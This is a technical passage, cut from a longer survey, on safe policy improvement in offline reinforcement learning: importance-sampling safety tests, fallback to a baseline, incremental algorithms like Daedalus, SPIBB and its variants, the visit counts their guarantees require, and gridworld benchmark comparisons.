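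Overfitting also happens without extreme weights, because the best of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If 100 policies are all exactly as good as the baseline, with independent estimates and σ = 0.5, the highest estimate from 10 training trajectories will be about 0.40 above the baseline. The predicted margin is only 0.13, so the search predicts that this policy will pass easily, but its true chance of passing is 5 per cent. A policy with a real gain of 0.1 would rarely have the highest estimate in this group. With a log of 5,000 trajectories, the search has 1,000 for training and the highest estimate among the 100 equal policies is only about 0.04 too high, so the better policy is usually selected.

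### Mixtures chosen by cross-validation

The k-fold version of the algorithm searches only among mixtures of the new policy and the initial policy, giving the new policy a weight α and the initial policy the rest. It chooses α in three steps.

1. It divides the training trajectories into k groups, where k is 20 or half the number of trajectories, whichever is smaller. Ten trajectories make five groups of two.
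2. For each α it tries, it leaves out one group, finds the best mixture on the rest, and scores that mixture on the group it left out. It repeats this for every group and averages the scores.
3. It keeps the α with the highest average and searches again on all the training data.

A mixture that copies one lucky trajectory scores badly on the groups that lack it, so cross-validation favours a smaller α. A small α also limits the influence of any one trajectory while keeping every trajectory in the estimate. If the initial policy takes each of three actions with probability 1/3, the ratio for a single decision can range from 0 to 3 for an unrestricted policy, and the weight over ten decisions can reach 59,049. With α = 0.1, each ratio stays between 0.9 and 1.2, and the ten-step weight between 0.35 and 6.2.

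The restriction also rules out the best policies. At α = 0.1, no action's probability can fall by more than a tenth of its initial value, so the new policy remains nearly as likely to choose the initial policy's bad actions. Thomas found that cross-validation slightly reduced performance in the gridworld when he used it with the BCa bootstrap and 700 trajectories. He concluded that overfitting was no longer a problem with that much data and that cross-validation had restricted the search more than necessary.

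### Results from a single log

In Mountain Car, Thomas and colleagues ran 100 trials each with logs of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories. With 50 trajectories and the concentration inequality, the algorithm kept the existing policy in all 100 trials, which puts the true fallback rate above about 97 per cent. The bound's last term, which subtracts at least 0.22 with 40 test trajectories, largely explains this result.

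The same version produced improvements at 900 trajectories, and with cross-validation it did so at 400. The next smaller size in the main comparison was 200, so the version without cross-validation may need somewhat fewer than 900. The t-test needed less data than the concentration inequality, and BCa needed the least. In the dissertation, the BCa versions already improved on the initial policy with 50 trajectories.

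At 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy, and Thomas reports that his algorithms returned a policy in every trial. For the concentration inequality, the fallback rate therefore fell from about 1 to about 0 as the log grew a hundredfold. For log sizes in between, the 2015 paper gives only mean performance, which is not enough to determine the fallback rate.

The dissertation repeats the experiment in the gridworld with refined forms of importance sampling, which weight each reward only by the decisions up to that point. Only the combination of BCa and cross-validation ever changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but every version improved it with 700. Cross-validation helped a great deal with the concentration inequality, probably because the bound's margin is so wide that a candidate far from the baseline has little chance of passing the safety test.

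Thomas and colleagues also considered *conservative policy iteration*, an older algorithm by Kakade and Langford (2002) with a stronger guarantee. If the current policy is far enough from optimal, the algorithm will, with high probability, change it and improve it. This guarantee requires fixing the amount of data in advance at a level that suffices in the worst case. In the gridworld, that amount was more than the 1,400 trajectories at which the plots ended, so the algorithm would not have made a single change. Thomas calls the comparison unfair, since Kakade and Langford meant their formulas to show how data needs grow with the size of a problem, not to serve as practical settings. Still, the comparison shows that an algorithm allowed to answer NSF can act as soon as the data happen to be favourable, without waiting for the amount needed to guarantee an improvement in the worst case.

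### Daedalus: trying again with better data

The batch algorithm takes one log and returns one answer. Thomas and colleagues also built Daedalus, an incremental version that works in rounds. It keeps a list of policies that have passed a safety test, starting with the initial policy.

1. It runs the policy on the list with the highest estimated performance and records β new trajectories. A fifth of them go into the training set and the rest into the test set.
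2. It runs the batch algorithm on the data collected so far.
3. If the candidate passes and its estimate beats every policy on the list, it joins the list and the algorithm empties the test set.

After an NSF, the current policy runs for another β trajectories before the next attempt. Falling back therefore delays improvement, and the fallback rate determines for how long. In the experiments, β was 50 for Mountain Car and 100 for the gridworld.

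Each improvement makes the next one easier to confirm, because data from a better policy are more informative about policies that are better still. In the example of the website with two adverts, an even mixture cut the variance of the ten-visit weight from 1,023 to about 8. If the site adopts that mixture and collects new data with it, the variance for the remaining step to the full new policy is about 4, so two small steps need far less data than one large step.

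The results were similar in Mountain Car, where after 200 trajectories the batch algorithm with the t-test or BCa reached a mean performance of about 0.6 and the incremental algorithm reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Some of this advantage may come from extra attempts. With β = 50, the incremental algorithm had run four safety tests by then, each with its own 5 per cent allowance for error, while the batch algorithm had run one.

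The incremental runs used a variant, Daedalus2, which never empties the test set. Its later tests have more data and narrower margins, so it falls back less often, but its guarantee is weaker because a candidate and its test are no longer independent. The old test data determined whether the previous candidate went into use, and therefore which trajectories the algorithm collected next. Those trajectories shape the next candidate, which is then tested on a set that includes the old data. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small, because the old data influence the next candidate mainly through a single yes-or-no result. The bias is absent until the policy first changes, since all trajectories up to then come from the initial policy regardless of the test data. With the concentration inequality, each test up to that point keeps its exact guarantee.

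Even with unbiased tests, the risk of error adds up over many rounds. The 2015 paper put the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ, capped at 1. The Mountain Car plot covers 900 trajectories, or 18 rounds, so with δ = 0.05 the limit is 90 per cent instead of 10. The corrected limit is the sum of the error limits for each round and may be too pessimistic. If the rounds were independent, the figure would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 60 per cent. However, the rounds share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the lower figure still holds. Testing more often shortens the wait but adds rounds, which raises the limit. UMass Amherst lists the safe reuse of test data as an open problem and suggests confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid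 however often one checks them.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar loop in environments that change smoothly over time. If a candidate fails, the existing policy runs again and collects more data. The existing policy's future performance is also uncertain, so the candidate's lower bound must exceed the existing policy's upper bound, and each bound gets half of the allowed error. If the two estimates are equally noisy, a normal approximation requires an estimated gain of 3.9 standard errors, compared with 1.65 against a fixed ρ₋. Passing the test with the same gain therefore takes nearly six times as much data, so more rounds end in a fallback.

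### When one policy collects all the data

Repeated rounds do not always lead to the best policy. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, ran an algorithm much like Daedalus2 in a 4 × 4 gridworld with an extra diagonal move. They used the t-test at δ = 0.05 and 40 trajectories per round. The algorithm took 22 rounds on average, or about 880 trajectories, to confirm an optimal policy, and in 5 of 50 runs it never confirmed one.

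Cohen and colleagues attribute the delay to how the data are collected. If one policy collects every trajectory, importance sampling gives precise estimates for policies that resemble it and noisy estimates for the rest. Similar candidates therefore pass more easily, the next batch of data is much like the last, and a good policy that differs from the one in use keeps failing. Their remedy is to train several candidates on resampled data and run all those that pass. This confirmed an optimal policy in all 50 runs, after 16 rounds on average, which saved about 240 trajectories. Their version of the older algorithm also raised ρ₋ as the policies in use improved, so its later tests were harder to pass than those in Daedalus2, where ρ₋ stayed fixed.

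In Mountain Car and in Acrobot, where a two-jointed arm has to swing itself upwards, both algorithms used mixtures that gave the earlier policy a weight of 0.9. With smaller weights, even the improved algorithm needed many more rounds. Each policy that passed was therefore only a small change from the earlier one, so counting passes alone would overstate the speed of progress. Over the whole learning period, the new method raised total returns by only 5 per cent in Mountain Car and 3 per cent in Acrobot, compared with 12 per cent in the gridworld.

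### The unused error allowance

Thomas and colleagues allowed a failure rate of 5 per cent. They observed no failures in the gridworld, and in Mountain Car the rate was below 0.6 per cent for every bound, with and without cross-validation. These results might seem to suggest that the tests were about eight times too strict and that most fallbacks were avoidable.

That conclusion goes too far, because a failure requires a candidate that is truly worse than ρ₋, and the search may seldom propose one when the initial policy leaves so much room for improvement. The BCa results support this explanation. BCa's error rate reached the full allowance on the gamma-distributed samples, but its failure rate in Mountain Car was below 0.6 per cent, so most of the gap there must come from good candidates.

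Comparing bounds on the same task gives better evidence of avoidable fallback. With 50 trajectories, BCa improved the Mountain Car policy while the concentration inequality never did, and BCa's failure rate remained far below the limit. Many of the concentration inequality's fallbacks with few trajectories therefore prevented no harm in this task. They occurred because its guarantee has to hold for any distribution of returns.

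Jiang and Li tested the effect of relaxing the safety test. They also used Mountain Car, with an initial policy that chose actions at random. Their 40 candidates came from four ways of splitting the data and ten mixtures with the initial policy. The learner scored each candidate by its estimated performance minus C standard errors. It chose the candidate with the highest score, or kept the initial policy if no score beat that policy's value. Results were best with C = 0, which removes the safety margin, because nearly all the candidates were good.

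They then repeated the experiment with candidates deliberately trained to perform badly. This time the learner became less safe as C fell. A designer who has only a log does not know which situation applies. With the advert example's gain of 0.05 and 500 trajectories, raising δ from 0.05 to 0.2 would cut the t-test's fallback rate from 36 to 12 per cent. This would do no harm if every candidate were an improvement, but a candidate only as good as the baseline would pass 20 per cent of the time, and a slightly worse one almost as often.

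Their doubly robust estimator avoided this trade-off. It produced much larger gains than ordinary importance sampling, which could not accept policies that differed much from the initial one. With the bad candidates and 5,000 trajectories, it was also at least as safe at the same C. However, the learner chose the best of 40 scores without correcting for the number of candidates, so its C does not correspond to an exact confidence level.

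### Studies that count fallbacks directly

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) plots the solution rate against the number of recorded episodes. In its tasks, a program has to work with partners it has not encountered before. The algorithm receives a short list of ready-made policies, tests each one with δ divided by the length of the list, and chooses the passing policy with the highest estimated return. If none passes, it returns no solution. Because the policies exist before the algorithm sees the data, there is no policy search that could overfit, and the solution rate reflects only the test and the estimator.

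The table gives the results for the t-test with a doubly robust estimator that also models the partners' behaviour.

| Task | Steps per episode | δ | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World (10 states) | 200 | 0.15 | about 25% at 20 episodes, higher with more |
| Blackjack (8,192 state-action pairs) | up to 10 | 0.05 | close to 0 until about 5,000 episodes |
| Level-Based Foraging (over 31,000 pairs) | 25 | 0.05 | about 75% at 10,000 episodes |

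Chain World has the longest episodes but needs the least data. It has only ten states, so a few episodes are enough to build a fairly accurate model of the environment, and the importance weights have little left to correct. Chain World also had a looser δ and may have had more acceptable policies on the list, whereas only one policy in Blackjack met the requirement. Without the model, step-by-step importance sampling rarely returned a policy in Chain World and never did in Blackjack, even with 10,000 episodes. This agrees with Jiang and Li's finding that the choice of estimator accounts for a large share of fallbacks.

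Zorzi and colleagues also ran an unconstrained learner, which always chose the policy with the highest estimated return. In Chain World and Blackjack, the requirement concerned agreement between the partners, which can conflict with reward. The unconstrained learner often broke it, in 10 to 25 per cent of Chain World runs. In Level-Based Foraging, the requirement was a minimum return, much like a test against a baseline. On smaller logs, the safety test prevented bad choices, but only by returning almost no policies. At about 5,000 episodes, the test began to pass policies consistently, and the unconstrained learner stopped choosing bad ones. At 10,000 episodes, the tested version still fell back in about a quarter of runs, although the unconstrained learner was no longer choosing bad policies.

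Refusals are also common in a related method whose guarantee covers the training data. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, select recorded trajectories that look safe, use 200 labelled examples to test whether at most a quarter of the selection is unsafe, and then train a policy to imitate the selection. With δ = 0.1, the test certified the selection on 4 of 15 simulated driving and movement tasks. On the other 11, the method trained a policy on a cautious selection and marked it as uncertified. The final policies stayed within their safety limits on 12 tasks, so at least 8 of the 11 refusals were on tasks where the final policy was safe. These refusals were not necessarily mistakes, because a policy can be safe even if more than a quarter of its training data is unsafe.

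Haroon and Fleming warn that when certificates are rare, more than a fraction δ of them can be wrong. The Blackjack results include a small example. On the smallest logs, the t-test version rarely returned a policy, and some of the few it returned broke the requirement.

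## Theory of falling back state by state

State-wise methods, which copy the baseline only for state-action pairs with too little data, use the log to build a model of the environment.

### Estimating the environment from counts

For each state x and action a, let N(x,a) be the number of times the log records a in x. The estimated probability of moving to a state x′ is the fraction of those times that x′ came next. On the website, if 200 returning visitors saw advert A and 50 of them clicked, the estimated probability of moving to the state "clicked last time" is 0.25. These probabilities describe an estimated environment, in which a computer can calculate any policy's performance without importance weights. An unconstrained learner finds the best policy in this estimated environment and releases it.

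The estimates for rarely visited pairs may be far off. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* therefore gives each pair an error bound,

e(x,a) = √( (2/N(x,a)) · log(|X||A|2^|X| / δ) ),

where |X| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions and log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated and true probabilities differ by no more than e(x,a) for every pair at once. The difference here is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states, so it runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 2 for probabilities with nothing in common. The factor |X||A| is there because the bound must cover every pair, and 2^|X| because it must cover every set of next states. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.71 after 100 visits and 0.07 after 10,000.

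An environment is plausible if it lies within these bounds for every pair. The true environment is plausible with probability at least 1 − δ, so a policy that beats the baseline in all plausible environments beats it in the true one with at least that probability.

### Comparing both policies in the same environment

The standard test compares the new policy's performance in its worst plausible environment with the baseline's performance in its best one. The 2016 paper shows with a small example why this is too strict. At a first, well-understood decision, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline. Both policies then take the same action in a poorly understood state, which yields either 10 or −10. The new policy therefore earns 11 or −9 in total, and the baseline earns 10 or −10. The standard test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although the new policy is better by 1 in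 either case. The test would also reject the baseline if it were compared with itself, because −10 is less than 10.

*Robust baseline regret* compares the two policies in the same environment. The learner looks for the policy π that maximises

the minimum, over plausible environments ξ, of ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(baseline, ξ).

In the example this minimum is 1, so the learner accepts the new policy. The baseline always scores 0, so the best score is never negative and the method doesn't need a separate NSF answer. The method can keep the baseline's action in the poorly understood state and still improve the first decision.

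The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose there are two plausible environments and two candidate policies, and each policy gains 1 over the baseline in a different environment and nothing in the other. Neither candidate guarantees an improvement, but an even mixture of the two gains 0.5 in both environments. A method that considered only non-random policies would fall back to the baseline here.

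Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves large cases efficiently in general. The 2016 paper's practical algorithm simplifies the problem by assuming no error in the estimates for the baseline's own actions. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that if the baseline takes every action at least some of the time, this assumption removes all the uncertainty and leaves an unconstrained learner. They add that the algorithm needs a conservative safety test to keep its guarantee, and that this test consistently failed in their experiments. The robust method with the standard test did no better in their 25-state gridworld, returning the baseline on every dataset of fewer than 50,000 trajectories.

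### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB). The user sets a threshold N∧, and the algorithm treats each state as follows.

1. It copies the baseline's probability for every action with too few visits to clear N∧.
2. It adds up the baseline's probabilities for the remaining actions and gives the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest estimated value.

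It then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

The paper illustrates the rule with a table for a state that has four actions, two of which, a₁ and a₄, have too few visits. The table also shows a relaxed variant, which may lower the probability of a rarely seen action but never raise it. The paper calls the original rule Π_b-SPIBB and the relaxed variant Π≤b-SPIBB.

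| Action | Estimated value | Enough visits? | Baseline | Π_b-SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| a₄ | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An unconstrained learner would always choose a₄, which has the highest estimate but little data behind it. Π_b-SPIBB moves only the 0.4 probability on a₂ to a₃. The estimated average value in this state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 under Π_b-SPIBB and 3.2 under Π≤b-SPIBB.

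Only Π_b-SPIBB has a guarantee. Suppose a₁ is really worth 10 and its low estimate came from a few unlucky visits. The baseline is then worth 3.5 in this state, Π_b-SPIBB 3.9 and Π≤b-SPIBB 3.2. Π≤b-SPIBB does worse than the baseline because it dropped a₁ on weak evidence. Π_b-SPIBB keeps its gain of 0.4 whatever a₁ and a₄ are worth, because it takes them as often as the baseline does, so their values cancel when the two policies are compared. The proof extends this idea to sequences of decisions by treating the copied choices as part of the environment. This requires the baseline to have produced the log, so that the log is a fair sample of what follows those choices. In the paper's experiments, Π≤b-SPIBB was nevertheless often the safer of the two.

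The rule also means that Π_b-SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there have visit counts above the threshold. If only one action does, it keeps its baseline probability. So if the baseline always takes the same action in a state, the algorithm never changes the policy there, however long the log. On the website, where the baseline shows advert A with probability 0.2, a threshold of 20 means the algorithm needs about 100 visits to a state before it can change the adverts there.

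### How many visits the guarantee requires

Laroche and colleagues first give a count that would make even the unconstrained learner safe. If every pair has at least

N∧ = (8V²max / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · log(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)

visits, then with probability 1 − δ the best policy in the estimated environment falls short of the baseline by no more than ζ. Vmax is an upper limit on the size of the return. Their gridworld has 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1. For ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calculation runs as follows.

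1. An error of e in the transition probabilities can shift a policy's calculated performance by up to e·Vmax/(1 − γ), or 20e. The comparison involves two policies, so 40e must not exceed 0.1, and e must be at most 0.0025.
2. The logarithm is log 4,000 + 25 log 2, or about 25.6.
3. The error bound is √(2 × 25.6 / N), which falls to 0.0025 when N is about 8.2 million.

The experiments used thresholds of about 5 to 20 visits, while the certified threshold is 8.2 million visits to each state-action pair. The largest gridworld dataset had 10,000 trajectories. If each takes about 20 steps, that is 200,000 steps across all 100 pairs, or about 2 per cent of what a single pair needs. At the certified threshold, SPIBB would copy the baseline for every pair in every one of these datasets and so return it unchanged. Reaching that threshold for every pair would take about 41 million trajectories even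 if the visits were spread evenly, and far more if the baseline takes some actions rarely.

SPIBB's own theorem does not require every pair to reach the threshold, since the algorithm copies the baseline on the others. It guarantees, again with probability 1 − δ, that the new policy loses no more than

ζ = (4Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ) ) − estimated gain,

where the estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated environment. If this gain is zero, ζ = 0.1 requires 32.8 million visits, four times the earlier count. The difference comes from a factor of 2 in one step of the proof. Laroche and colleagues suspect that this factor is unnecessary but have not proved it.

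A large estimated gain can make ζ zero or negative, in which case the theorem guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the baseline. The gridworld baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy scores 0.6, so the true gain cannot exceed 0.2. At 8.2 million visits, the first term of the formula is also 0.2, so even a policy with the largest possible gain would barely meet the condition for the guarantee.

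At practical thresholds, the formula gives no useful limit on losses. With N∧ = 20, its first term is 128, although returns in the gridworld lie between 0 and 1. With N∧ = 5, the error bound on the transition probabilities is 3.2, although two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2. The baseline scores 0.4 and no policy scores below 0, so the loss can never exceed 0.4. Without an estimated gain, the theorem guarantees even this limit only after about 2 million visits. SPIBB does achieve improvements in experiments, but the evidence that it is safe at those thresholds comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

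Lowering the confidence level from 95 to 50 per cent reduces the count of 8.2 million by only 9 per cent, because δ appears inside the logarithm. Doubling the allowed loss divides the count by four. Doubling the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps here, multiplies the count by four if Vmax stays the same. This growth is still much slower than in the worst case for importance sampling, where every additional step can double the data needed.

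### What the slack permits

The tolerance ζ makes this guarantee weaker than a whole-policy test against the baseline's performance. A method could return a policy slightly worse than the baseline in every run and still satisfy it. In the gridworld, ζ = 0.1 allows a policy to lose a quarter of the baseline's performance. A run that ends 0.05 below the baseline counts as a failure in the earlier sections but not under this guarantee. Failure rates from the two kinds of method are therefore comparable only if both use the same tolerance.

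In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) also point out that SPIBB copies the baseline in places, so the baseline must itself be safe, and that the guarantee does not cover how often the new policy enters a dangerous state. They use the log to estimate the worst-case risk of each action and bar the riskiest ones before SPIBB optimises the rest. The user must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

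### Reducing the required count

Most of the logarithm in the gridworld calculation comes from 2^|X|, which allows for any action leading to any state. A move in the gridworld can lead to at most four squares. If the algorithm could use that fact, the exponent would fall from 25 to 4, and the 32.8 million would fall to about 14 million.

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, obtain a similar reduction without knowing the layout. They replace each transition with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the next state was s₁ and, if not, whether it was s₂. Each question has two answers, so 2^|X| becomes 2². More probabilities must now be bounded at once, but their number affects only the logarithm, which becomes log(8|X|²|A|²/δ). The questions appear only in the proof, and SPIBB itself runs as before. With four actions, the new count is lower than the old one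 in any problem with at least seven states.

Their second improvement treats each yes-or-no answer as the toss of a biased coin. Instead of using a general inequality, they calculate an interval for the coin's bias from the beta distribution, starting from a uniform prior. The table gives the number of visits each pair needs for ζ = 0.1 when the estimated gain is zero, with four actions and the other gridworld values unchanged.

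| Number of states | SPIBB's theorem | Yes-or-no questions | With the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million | 13 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million | 22 million |

SPIBB's count grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, while the new counts grow only with the logarithm of that number. The reduction is large in big problems, but every count in the table is still more than an ordinary log can supply, and Wienhöft and colleagues call the counts infeasible in practice. In their experiments they chose a practical threshold for SPIBB, calculated the ζ it implied, and then found the lower threshold that gives the same ζ under the new bounds. With the beta distribution, improvement in the gridworld began at about half the dataset size. The two thresholds give the same guarantee, but it is vacuous in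 a problem like the gridworld, because SPIBB's theorem allows a loss of 18 even with 1,000 visits per pair.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) increases the counts without changing the threshold. Many environments repeat the same probabilities in different places. On a slippery floor, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If the user knows which state-action pairs share their probabilities, the algorithm can add their visits together, even if the probabilities are unknown. Ten such pairs with 30 visits each would then each have a count of 300, so SPIBB could optimise all ten at a threshold of 200.

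In the gridworld and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100. If all 100 pairs in the gridworld shared their probabilities, the 13 million visits could come from all of them together, which would take about 670,000 trajectories of 20 steps each. That is far fewer than the tens of millions needed without pooling, but still 67 times the largest dataset that Laroche and colleagues used.

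Pooling also spreads mistakes, because one wrong estimate affects every pair that shares it. In some runs the new policy performed worse than the baseline, by a larger margin than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors suppressed this effect and kept most of the saving. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses stayed within the allowed ζ, but this is weak evidence of safety because ζ was so large, about 41 and 19 at those two thresholds and about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task.

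They also remove some pairs without using any data. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst possible outcome, no optimal policy would take it, so the algorithm can delete it in advance. This reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude in the taxi task and in a version of Pac-Man, but had no effect in the other three environments. A more exact version of the check took six hours to determine that it could not remove one particular pair.

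### A softer rule and the flaw in its proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, since an action just below it keeps its baseline probability exactly, while one just above it may lose all of it. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget ε for each state. A new policy π must satisfy

Σₐ e(x,a) · |π(a|x) − baseline(a|x)| ≤ ε,

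so changes to well-recorded actions use little of the budget and changes to rare ones use a lot. Suppose the website's error bound is 0.1 for advert B and 0.5 for the rarer advert A, and the budget is 0.12. The algorithm can then move 0.2 of probability from one advert to the other, since 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.12.

The guarantee for this method, Soft-SPIBB, assumes that the error bound for the next state-action pair is, on average, less than 1/γ times the bound for the current one. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that this assumption fails in very simple environments. Suppose a state has one action, which leads with equal probability to either of two other states that can't be reached any other way. Each of the two has about half as many visits as the first state, so its error bound is about √2, or 1.41, times as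 large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. Scholl and colleagues also searched randomly generated environments and found none in which the assumption held for every pair with γ above 0.6.

Nadjahi and colleagues had stated openly that their guarantee depended on this assumption, which partly answers the criticism. But a guarantee is of little use if its condition almost never holds, and Wienhöft and colleagues accept the criticism. The criticism does not apply to Π_b-SPIBB, which Scholl and colleagues describe as provably safe.

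Scholl and colleagues also repaired the soft method by requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the average returns that followed each action in the log. If those returns are independent, with probability 1 − δ the loss is at most ε·Gmax/(1 − γ), where Gmax is the largest possible size of a return. The error bound for this version also has no 2^|X| term.

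The repaired theorem requires far fewer visits to certify a small change than a large one. For the 25-state case with a permitted loss of 0.1, moving all the probability from one action to another requires about 2.7 million visits to each. Moving a tenth of it requires about 27,000, and moving a hundredth about 270. A log of moderate size is therefore enough to certify only a very small change.

As with SPIBB, the settings that perform well are far from those that give a useful guarantee. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the methods for performance alone, the best settings for the soft versions had δ = 1, a confidence level of zero, and the best thresholds for SPIBB were 7 and 10 visits. In their separate tests of the guarantees, the bounds became useful only with huge amounts of data.

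### Measuring fallback within a policy

The share of state-action pairs that SPIBB copies from the baseline is easy to count, but it can overstate the share of decisions that SPIBB copies. In the four-action example, SPIBB copies half of the pairs, but the baseline chooses those two actions only 30 per cent of the time. The share of pairs copied is never lower than their share of logged decisions, because SPIBB copies the pairs with the fewest visits.

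Each copied pair has at most N∧ visits, so the share of logged decisions that fall on copied pairs cannot exceed the number of pairs times N∧, divided by the number of steps in the log. For the gridworld with N∧ = 20 and trajectories of 20 steps, this limit is 10 per cent at 1,000 trajectories and 1 per cent at 10,000. At the certified threshold of 8.2 million visits, the copied share is 100 per cent for both log sizes.

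SPIBB can leave the policy unchanged even when the copied share is low, because it can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well recorded. Suppose a state has 1,000 visits, and the baseline took its usual action on 990 of them and a different action on 10. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB copies the baseline's probability only for the rare action, which accounts for 1 per cent of decisions, but its policy in that state is still identical to the baseline. If fallback were measured as the share of visits to states where the policy stays the same, it would be 100 per cent in this state.

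## Benchmarks against learners without a guarantee

Researchers have to run a cautious method and an unconstrained learner on the same logs to find out how much data the cautious method needs before it matches the other. Laroche and colleagues did this for SPIBB, which copies the baseline for state-action pairs with few visits. They generated a random log, ran every algorithm on it, and calculated the true performance of each resulting policy. They repeated this 100,000 times for each log size. Later studies of state-wise methods have largely kept this design.

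### The gridworld comparison

The first environment was the 25-state gridworld, a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the top right. A move goes in the chosen direction 75 per cent of the time, to each side 10 per cent of the time, and backwards 5 per cent of the time. Each step reduces the final reward by 5 per cent, so the baseline's score of 0.4 corresponds to about 18 steps, and the best possible score of 0.6 to about 10.

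The logs held between 10 and 10,000 trajectories. The two versions of SPIBB competed with four other learners. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment with states and actions.)

- Basic RL is the unconstrained learner.
- HCPI, short for high-confidence policy improvement, is an adaptation of the held-out test of Thomas and colleagues.
- Robust MDP chooses the policy that performs best in its worst plausible environment.
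- RaMDP, or reward-adjusted MDP, subtracts a penalty from the reward of each state-action pair. The penalty is larger for pairs with fewer visits.

For each log size, Laroche and colleagues reported the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1 per cent (1,000 runs). If the second mean is above the baseline, fewer than 1 per cent of runs did worse than the baseline, because otherwise all of the worst 1,000 would be below it. Neither mean gives the fallback rate.

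Basic RL improved on the baseline on average, but its mean stayed well short of 0.6 and sometimes fell as the log grew. RaMDP and Π≤b-SPIBB, the relaxed variant that may lower the probability of a rare action, had the best means overall, with Π_b-SPIBB not far behind. HCPI improved less than Basic RL on small logs and slightly more on large ones, so the two match at some log size between 10 and 10,000 trajectories.

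The methods differed more clearly in their worst runs. Basic RL's worst 1 per cent of runs were very poor, sometimes even on very large logs. RaMDP had a good mean but some catastrophic runs on small logs. Π≤b-SPIBB stayed above the baseline, while Π_b-SPIBB dropped slightly below it on logs of 10 trajectories when the threshold N∧ was low. Raising N∧ to 20 made SPIBB more cautious and safe, and it still came close to the optimum on large logs.

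In this environment, SPIBB's caution reduced its average performance little or not at all. An unconstrained learner that occasionally produces a terrible policy lowers its average more than SPIBB does by copying the baseline.

### Why more data can make the unconstrained learner worse

Laroche and colleagues trace the catastrophic runs to actions that the baseline takes very rarely. Even a large log may contain such an action only once or twice in a given state, and so few observations can be badly misleading when the agent sometimes slips.

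From the square immediately to the left of the goal, moving right reaches the goal 75 per cent of the time. Moving left reaches it only 5 per cent of the time, when the agent slips backwards. If the log contains a single left move from this square, and the agent slipped into the goal on that move, then moving left always reaches the goal in the estimated environment. Basic RL therefore always moves left from this square, which in the real environment usually takes the agent away from the goal. Any one such accident is unlikely, but something similar can happen in any of the gridworld's 100 state-action pairs.

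An action that never appears in the log does no such harm, because Basic RL assigns it the lowest possible value and avoids it if there is any recorded alternative. The risk begins once an action appears. The table shows the probability that a log contains an action exactly once or twice in a state, for a rare action and for one that the policy takes a quarter of the time.

| Visits to the state | Action taken once in 1,000 visits | Action taken once in 4 visits |
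|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 47% |
| 100 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 55% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

For the rare action, the risk rises as the log grows and peaks after more than 1,000 visits. This probably explains why Basic RL's mean sometimes fell with more data.

Laroche and colleagues also ran the experiment with a log collected by a policy that chooses all four actions equally often (right-hand column), keeping the same baseline for SPIBB to copy. Basic RL no longer got worse with more data, and it became safe at 100 trajectories. RaMDP lost its advantage over Basic RL, and HCPI had more difficulty improving on the baseline.

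Both versions of SPIBB still did clearly better than the other methods in the worst runs, although their theory requires the baseline to have collected the log. They were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and logs of 20 trajectories or fewer. Π_b-SPIBB was now slightly ahead of Π≤b-SPIBB. When a reasonably good baseline collects the data, rare actions are usually bad, so Π≤b-SPIBB gains by dropping them. It loses this advantage when the logged actions were chosen at random, because an action's count is then unrelated to its quality.

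Uneven data therefore causes much of the unconstrained learner's poor performance. A website that showed its adverts in more equal proportions would need SPIBB's protection less, but it would have to show visitors the worse adverts more often while collecting the log.

### Weak and strong baselines

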